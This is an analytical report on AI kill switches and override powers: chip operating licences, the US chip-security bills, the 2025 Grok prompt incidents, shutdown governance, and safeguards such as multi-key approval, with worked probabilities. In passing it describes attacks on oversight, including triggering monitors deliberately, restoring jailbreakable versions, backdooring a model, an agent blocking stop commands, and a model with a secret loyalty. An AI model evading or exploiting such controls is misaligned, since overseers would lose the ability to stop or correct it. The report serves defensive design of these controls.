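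Security would suffer much more if officials had their own connection to the developer's systems, or if a supplier added a remote switch to copies on customers' isolated networks, such as the Pentagon's. Either would create a new route that needed protection at both ends, and the FBI breach suggests that the government's end may be no safer than the company's.

A shutdown doesn't require anyone to keep old data, so the worry about forward secrecy hardly applies to it. If officials could also read what users have asked a model, the worry would apply fully, because the host would have to store those requests for as long as officials might want them. Complexity is a problem for any override, but a command to stop is simpler than a system for recovering keys from millions of devices.

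The most important difference between a wiretap and a shutdown is secrecy. A wiretap is useful only if its target doesn't notice it, which makes misuse hard to notice as well. A shutdown can be public, so the operator can rehearse it and outsiders can inspect the procedure. Users will also know within minutes if someone has used it.

But emergency shutdowns do share the problems of speed and jurisdiction. If an agent can do serious damage within an hour, officials will want a switch that works in minutes, and every extra approval that would stop a thief also delays a legitimate order. A developer that builds a direct control for the US government will also find it harder to refuse one to China or the EU, and each additional government brings more officials and more credentials to steal.

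### What a thief could do with each power

An override that can only stop a model is much less useful to a thief than one that can change the model or read its data. The table compares these kinds of override for the hospital's assistant.

| Stolen power | What the thief could do | Would the hospital notice? | How could the supplier repair the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the model | Take the assistant away from one hospital or every customer | Yes, though it may look like an ordinary fault | Lock the thief out and restart the service |
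| Rolling it back | Restore a version with a known weakness | Perhaps, if a familiar feature disappears | Restore the current version and check letters written in the meantime |
| Changing its behaviour | Alter doses, favour one company's drugs or add a backdoor | Possibly never | Find every change and check everything the model has written since |
| Reading its data | Copy patients' details | Probably not, because the assistant works as usual | It cannot get the copies back |

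Someone who steals a stop command can choose when the assistant stops working and for whom, but can't change what it writes. Suppose the supplier's assistants draft 50,000 letters an hour for all the hospitals it serves. Stopping them for six hours would delay 300,000 letters, and staff at every hospital would soon notice that something was wrong. A thief who could change the model's behaviour might instead put a wrong dose in one of every 10,000 letters. Doctors could easily take five wrong doses an hour for ordinary mistakes, but after 30 days there would be 3,600 dangerous letters.

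The outage could still do great harm. Many products may depend on one foundation model, so a single stolen credential could stop all of them at once. The thief can also time the outage to do the most damage. If a hospital uses an AI model to watch its network for intruders, an attacker would want to stop that model just before breaking in.

A stop power is no more secure than the process for deciding to use it, because an attacker may be able to cause an outage by manipulating that process, without stealing anything. If a monitor stops a model automatically, an attacker who learns what triggers the monitor can set it off deliberately. Attackers may also try to convince the people with authority that an incident is worse than it is.

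Rollback gives a thief subtler options, but the thief can restore only versions that the operator has saved. That limit may not help much, because developers often disclose what was wrong with an old version. For example, if a thief restored the version of Fable 5 from before Anthropic added its new classifier, the jailbreak that Amazon found would work again, and most customers would see no difference.

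These distinctions matter only if the software enforces them. In many systems, the easiest way to let someone stop a service is to give them an administrator's account, which can usually also change the service and read its data. A contract may describe this as a shutdown power, but an attacker who takes over the account can do everything the account allows. A separate command that can only stop the model is safer. It should stop the whole service, because an attacker who could turn off only the filters would in effect change the model's behaviour.

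The owner has to weigh these risks against the danger of having no override. If someone activates a backdoor in the hospital's assistant, stopping it quickly could prevent far more harm than a false shutdown would cause. For a hosted model, a narrow stop command probably improves security on balance, because the host needs some way to stop the model anyway. The case for a power to change the model's behaviour at an official's direction is much weaker, because someone who stole that power could do more harm with it and the hospital might never find out.

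### Operating licences for chips

Some proposals would put the override in the chips that run AI models, so it would also reach open-weight models and stolen copies. The best-known is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It proposes a security module on every high-performance AI chip made for data centres. The module would check that the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) was genuine and up to date and, where required, that the chip had a current operating licence. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from working.

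The manufacturer or a regulator would renew each chip's licence periodically, and could refuse if the owner had obtained the chip in breach of export rules or would not take part in a legally required check. In *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024), Tim Fist, one of the three researchers behind the proposal, suggested a more ambitious use, in which a chip might run a model only if the model had scored well enough on a safety evaluation.

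CNAS says its proposal requires neither secret monitoring of users nor insecure "back doors". Under the definitions at the start, a licence that the buyer knows about is an override. It is also close to a pure stop power, because the issuer can withhold permission to run the chip but doesn't see what the chip is calculating. The main danger is therefore a mass outage, which would affect all the work on those chips, not just one model.

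The size of that danger depends on how licences end. Suppose each licence lasts 30 days, chips renew when 10 days remain, and renewal dates are spread evenly. If an attacker knocked out the issuer's computers, no chip would stop for 10 days. After that, about 5% of chips would stop each day until all had stopped on day 30. The issuer would have time to recover or to send licences by another route. If the issuer could also cancel licences instantly, a thief with its credentials might stop every connected chip at once. Relying on expiry alone is therefore safer, but nearly useless against an agent that officials need to stop within the hour.

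Someone who stole the key for signing licences could also use it to keep smuggled chips running. As with Clipper, the control would fail at its purpose without directly harming law-abiding users.

CNAS acknowledges that existing technology is not strong enough. Chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already have many of the necessary features, but their makers did not typically design them to withstand a well-funded attacker with the chip in a laboratory. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate protection. It recommended starting with chips that would reveal any tampering, which is enough where inspectors can visit. It also recommended paying outsiders to look for flaws before anyone relies on the system.

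### China, Nvidia and the H20

The proposal soon caused trouble for Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips, and American experts who had said the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

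On 5 August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips do not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that a hardware kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He also rejected a comparison between kill switches and the feature that lets people find or erase a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use that feature.

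Outsiders can't easily confirm Reber's claim that the chips have no hidden functions, although the regulator gave no proof for its accusation. His advice is sound for a secret or instant remote switch, but less convincing for a disclosed licence that expires slowly. Clipper is also an imperfect comparison, because it was designed to let the government read private calls, and the flaw that Blaze found did not let hackers in. Both sides also had commercial motives, since Nvidia wanted to keep selling in China and Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

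Supporters of chip controls answer that how a control is designed matters more than whether it exists. In December 2024, CNAS contrasted a notorious NSA design with Apple's Secure Enclave, a module that deters theft and blocks unauthorised software while protecting the customer's privacy. On this view, a control is acceptable if buyers know about it and it can do only one narrow thing.

A location check is the narrowest example. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds has come from at most 1,500 kilometres away:

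distance ≤ (300 km per ms × 10 ms) ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

A location check can show that a chip is still near where its buyer said it would be, but nobody can use it to stop the chip or see what it is computing. An attacker who broke into the server used for the check would learn roughly where the chips were. That might matter a great deal to an army, but much less to a hospital.

Disclosure does not fully reassure a suspicious customer. A Chinese company can read a description of the location check, but it still has to trust that the chip does nothing else and that a later firmware update won't add a shutdown command. Thompson's compiler raises the same problem, because a customer can learn little from published plans about what the maker built. Independent testing would help if the testers could examine the chip and each update, and if China accepted their findings.

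### The US chip-security bills

In December 2026, Congress was close to requiring a way to locate exported AI chips, but not a way to switch them off. The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from moving advanced AI chips to China. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's requirement that the mechanism reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

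The department could choose among several methods, including signals from the chip and visits to the buyer's premises. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections when they should be random, because a smuggler who knows the date can move the evidence. The one-year limit is also long for a problem that already exists, though the department could act sooner.

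The chip industry has resisted the tracking requirements. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Even if his account is true, it does not contradict what Reber wrote, because a company that can track its chips may still oppose a kill switch.

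Supporters attached the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. It includes the act along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Together the three would restrict exports of chips and the machines that make them. On 9 December the text still needed final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass it within days.

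If the location requirement becomes law in the committee's form, the security risk will depend largely on which method the Commerce Department picks. Inspections would not give anyone remote access to the chips. Location signals would cost less to repeat and would be harder to prepare for, but every exported chip would have to respond to messages from an outside server. The chipmaker would then have to make sure that the server could not make the chip do anything except reply.

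## Who should hold override access, and how can misuse be prevented?

People with legitimate access to an override can misuse it, so keeping thieves out is not enough. The best public example is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network, X. In 2025 Grok's behaviour changed three times in ways that xAI later disowned. Each time, only the model's instructions changed, which can be done in minutes, and its weights stayed the same.

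### Three changes to Grok in 2025

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", according to Fortune (2025). He also said that Musk had not been involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out, though this does not establish how long the instruction had been active. Babuschkin said xAI's code reviewers had missed the change, according to eWeek. VentureBeat reports that Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could change the prompt without review.

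At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorised and bypassed its existing review process. Newsday (2025) attributes the change to an employee, but xAI did not name anyone. The replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and many were deleted.

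xAI then announced three controls. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It would add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. And a team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than eight weeks later, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated some of the code that feeds instructions to the bot. The update accidentally restored old instructions, including one not to worry about offending "politically correct" people and another to match the tone of the post it was answering. The next day Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI says its staff noticed bad replies that morning, but they did not switch the bot off until 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the company apologised and blamed obsolete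 code. Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, called it "a bug, plain and simple" in a letter to members of Congress that Jewish Insider obtained.

xAI deleted the old instructions, tested the repaired bot on simulated versions of the conversations that had gone wrong, and promised more testing before future releases.

The controls from May did little to prevent the July failure. Willison found that xAI's published prompts, which staff updated by hand, lacked an instruction the company blamed for the failure, and recommended publishing each new prompt automatically. Automatic publishing might not have been enough, because the old code added its instructions separately, so a complete record would have to include everything the model receives when it answers. The monitoring team, if it existed by then, did not get the bot switched off until at least three hours after staff saw the problem.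 In July, members of Congress asked xAI which checks it had actually put in place after May, in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office.

These explanations come from xAI, which had an interest in blaming a junior employee or a bug. But xAI was more open than some competitors. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed none of the system prompts for their frontier systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), so outsiders would have found it harder to notice an instruction like February's in ChatGPT or Gemini.

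A review process also may not bind the person who owns the company. After xAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, a group of House Democrats asked whether Musk could "unilaterally access, modify, or influence" the military's version of Grok, Jewish Insider reports. xAI had promised in May to stop employees from changing Grok's prompt without review. If Musk can dismiss the reviewers, that promise does not rule out a change he wants.

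### Who decides, what stops and on what evidence

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier found current proposals "dangerously unclear" about who triggers a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified. These three choices depend on one another. A developer can reasonably pause one feature for an hour because of a single worrying report. Stopping a model for every customer for several weeks calls for much stronger evidence and a decision by someone other than the official who first raised the alarm.

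The July Grok shutdown was easy to justify because anyone could read the offensive posts and xAI did not need outside permission to act. The company switched off the bot's replies on X but left other services that used the same model running. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 was much harder to justify, because it led to a worldwide shutdown of two models and officials did not publish their evidence. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for when to use it.

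A shutdown should not have to wait for conclusive evidence either. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall reports a warning from Mark Nitzberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, that people may have to decide before they have all the information. One solution is to require more evidence for longer and broader shutdowns. If one doctor reports a wrong dose, the hospital's supplier could hold back that ward's letters while someone checks. If the supplier can reproduce the fault, it could stop the assistant at every hospital. OpenAI's 30-minute rule similarly allows a pause on weak evidence because a false alarm does relatively little harm.

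Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies need to settle such policies in advance, or "they have no prayer" of making a kill switch work. A policy should also name the people who will carry out a shutdown order. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it.

### Developer, regulator, court or shared control

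No single decision-maker is best on every count.

| Decision-maker | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Main danger of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Minutes to hours for a hosted model | Knows the model best, but may not see harm elsewhere | Low, since it pays for a shutdown | Commercial: keeping a profitable but dangerous model running |
| Regulator | Hours to days | Depends on its staff; can compare several companies | Independent of the developer, but not of the government | Political: punishing a critic or favouring a rival |
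| Court | Usually days to months | Strong on law; relies on others for technical evidence | High | Lower, though a rich company can use delay to its advantage |
| Shared control | As slow as the last approval needed | Can combine all of the above | High if the members are really separate | Deadlock, or an agreement among members to protect each other |

The main problem with relying on a developer to use an override is that it may not want to. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that the "incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown disrupts operations and hurts the company's competitive position. This is slightly too strong as a general rule, since OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update and xAI switched off Grok's replies without being ordered to. But both faults embarrassed the company in public. A developer has much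 less reason to act if the harm falls on strangers, or if the fault is profitable and nobody else has noticed it.

A regulator can act against a reluctant company. The U.S. House bill would give this role to the Secretary of Homeland Security. In remarks published by his office, Rep. Lieu says the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. But officials may use the power for other purposes. Judge Lin's ruling that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public statements makes this a practical concern, even though an appeals court upheld a related measure.

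Officials may also act too readily because voters are frightened. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. An official will get more blame for leaving a dangerous model running than for stopping a safe one, at least until hospitals and businesses complain about the shutdown.

Courts are better placed to resist that pressure, but they are slow. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic legal way to cut a system's power is through the courts, and that officials could not complete this process quickly. Judges also need time to hear technical evidence from both sides. Courts are therefore better suited to deciding whether an emergency shutdown should continue than to starting one.

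Control can be shared by requiring several bodies to approve the same action, or by giving each a different part of the job. Slashdot describes a 2024 proposal that included both. Several parties would have to approve potentially risky AI training before it went ahead on a large scale, and a regulator would renew chips' operating licences while the chips' manufacturer administered them.

Requiring several approvals makes more sense for starting something risky than for stopping it. If the parties can't agree on a training run, it doesn't start and the world is no worse off, but an agent that is breaking into computers will carry on while they disagree about stopping it.

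A reasonable arrangement would let the developer stop its own model immediately. If the developer refused, a regulator could order a stop lasting a few days, and only a judge could extend it. Similarly, a US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to a longer period. The regulator would have to assemble its evidence quickly, and a company that disagreed could get a hearing without filing a lawsuit. Neither the regulator nor the judge would need the power to rewrite a model's instructions.

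### Safeguards and the failures they address

According to an opinion article in CyberScoop, legally required kill switches are another form of backdoor, and defenders will usually fail to protect them. The telecommunications and chip cases show that the danger depends heavily on the design. Seven safeguards can reduce the danger, and each addresses a different failure.

| Safeguard | What it requires | Failure it addresses |
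|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each account can do only what its holder's job requires | Someone with a stop account changes the model or reads its data |
| Approval by several people | Software rejects a command until enough people approve it | One person acts alone |
| Signed commands | Each approver signs the exact order with a secret key | An attacker forges, alters or repeats an order |
| Logs the administrator cannot alter | A separate system keeps the record | Someone misuses the override and hides it |
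| Expiry dates | Access and orders end unless somebody renews them | Old credentials still work, or a temporary shutdown never ends |
| Drills | Staff practise stopping and restarting the system | The procedure turns out not to work |
| Backup systems | Customers have another way to do the work | A shutdown harms people who depend on the service |

Least privilege works best if the software includes narrow powers, like the single-session stop that Axios describes in MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch. The hospital's supplier could let its night staff end a session and reserve the larger powers for managers. Permission to edit the system prompt should be separate from these powers.

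Software has to enforce the rule that several people approve a change. Someone at xAI bypassed its review in May. A better system would refuse to load a prompt without a second person's approval. This would not have prevented the February change if the reviewers overlooked it, and it might not have prevented the July one, because reviewers may not have realised that the update would bring back old instructions. Testing the complete system before release is the better defence against accidents like the one in July.

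A signed command should state which model to stop, for whom, from what time and for how long, and include a single-use number. The software checks the signatures against its list of authorised people. Without the time and number, an attacker who copied a genuine stop order in March could send it again in June. Signatures don't protect against an approver who signs without reading the command or under threat.

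The software can make a log hard to alter unnoticed by adding to each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one. If an administrator edits an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. The administrator could recalculate them all, so someone outside the supplier, such as the hospital, should regularly receive a copy of the latest fingerprint. A log makes misuse easier to prove, and therefore riskier for the person responsible, although it cannot stop it.

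Expiry dates are useful for credentials, orders and instructions. The attackers who uploaded the last malicious Ultralytics packages used an access key that nobody had cancelled. The export order against Anthropic applied "until further notice", so officials did not have to justify keeping it. Knight Capital and xAI both suffered harm from old code they had stopped using but not removed. If xAI's software had rejected instructions past their expiry date, the July update might have caused an error message instead of 16 hours of offensive posts.

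Nitzberg suggests a much shorter expiry period for data-centre chips, which would stop working unless a message arrived "from the authorities" every minute. An agent could not keep running by blocking a stop command, because the chips would need continuing permission. But a broken cable could also stop the chips, and an attacker who interrupted the messages for a minute could cause an outage at a whole data centre. Whoever sent the messages would also have a permanent veto over all work on those chips.

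A drill should test whether staff can reach the approvers at night, how long the shutdown takes, and whether the service restarts correctly. It should also include a forged order that staff are supposed to reject, because staff who practice only with genuine orders may learn to obey any message that sounds urgent.

Backup systems matter even if nobody misuses the override. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns organisations to plan for a shutdown, and TechTarget advises technology executives to cover override powers in their contracts before any law requires it. A hospital's contract for an AI assistant, for example, could state who may stop the assistant, how the supplier will announce a shutdown and how doctors can retrieve unfinished letters.

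A backup that uses the same foundation model or cloud company as the main system could fail at the same time. When Fable 5 became unavailable in June 2026, customers could switch to Opus 4.8, but that would not have helped if Anthropic's whole service had stopped. A good backup also makes the override easier to use responsibly, because the people deciding have less reason to fear a false alarm.

### How many people should have to agree?

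Requiring more approvals for an override makes misuse harder, but it also raises the risk that nobody can stop the model in time.

Suppose the supplier gives a key to each of three people. Each key has a 5% chance of theft in a given year, and each holder has a 90% chance of being reachable in an emergency. Assume for now that these chances are independent, so one theft or absence doesn't make another more likely. If a command needs two keys, a thief has to steal exactly two or all three:

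chance of misuse = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.73%

The supplier can act in an emergency if at least two holders are reachable:

availability = 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2%

| Keys required | Chance in a year that a thief gets enough keys | Chance that enough holders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 14.3% | 99.9% |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 97.2% |
| Three of three | 0.01% | 72.9% |

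Requiring two keys instead of one cuts the risk of misuse by about 95% and lowers availability by less than three percentage points. Requiring a third key removes most of the remaining risk, but the supplier would then be unable to act in more than a quarter of emergencies.

The best number of keys to require depends on how harmful a missed emergency is compared with a malicious shutdown. Suppose there is one real emergency a year, and a thief with enough keys always uses them. If the two outcomes are equally harmful, requiring two keys is best, with about 3.5 bad outcomes in 100 years, compared with 14.4 for one key and 27.1 for three. If a missed emergency is more than about five times as harmful as a malicious shutdown, requiring one key does less damage overall.

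This is a good reason to set different requirements for different powers. Any one holder could pause the hospital's assistant for an hour, but two would have to agree to keep it off for longer. Changing what the assistant writes is rarely as urgent and could do far more harm if misused, so the supplier might require all three holders to agree.

These figures are too optimistic if the holders have something in common. If all three work for the supplier, one executive can pressure them all, and the same fake email might fool them all. They may also be on the same flight or at the same company party during an emergency.

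Shared software can be just as damaging. Suppose all three keep their keys in the same password manager, and there is a 2% chance each year that a thief breaks into it and steals all the keys. The risk of misuse with two keys rises from 0.73% to 2.7%. With three keys it rises from 0.01% to 2.0%, about 160 times as high. The third key adds very little protection because the easiest way to steal one key, breaking into the password manager, also gives the thief the other two.

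Availability suffers in the same way. If the supplier can reach the holders only through one messaging service, and that service has a 5% chance of being down in an emergency, the two-key figure falls from 97.2% to 92.3%. The chance of an outage could be higher, since an attacker who expects a shutdown would have a good reason to disable the service first.

The supplier could make the keyholders more independent by giving one key to its own engineer, one to the hospital and one to an outside security firm, each with a separate device and login system. The keyholders should also be able to reach each other without using the supplier's network. Even then, they may share a weakness without noticing it, for example if they all ask the same AI model whether an alert is genuine and that model has a secret loyalty.
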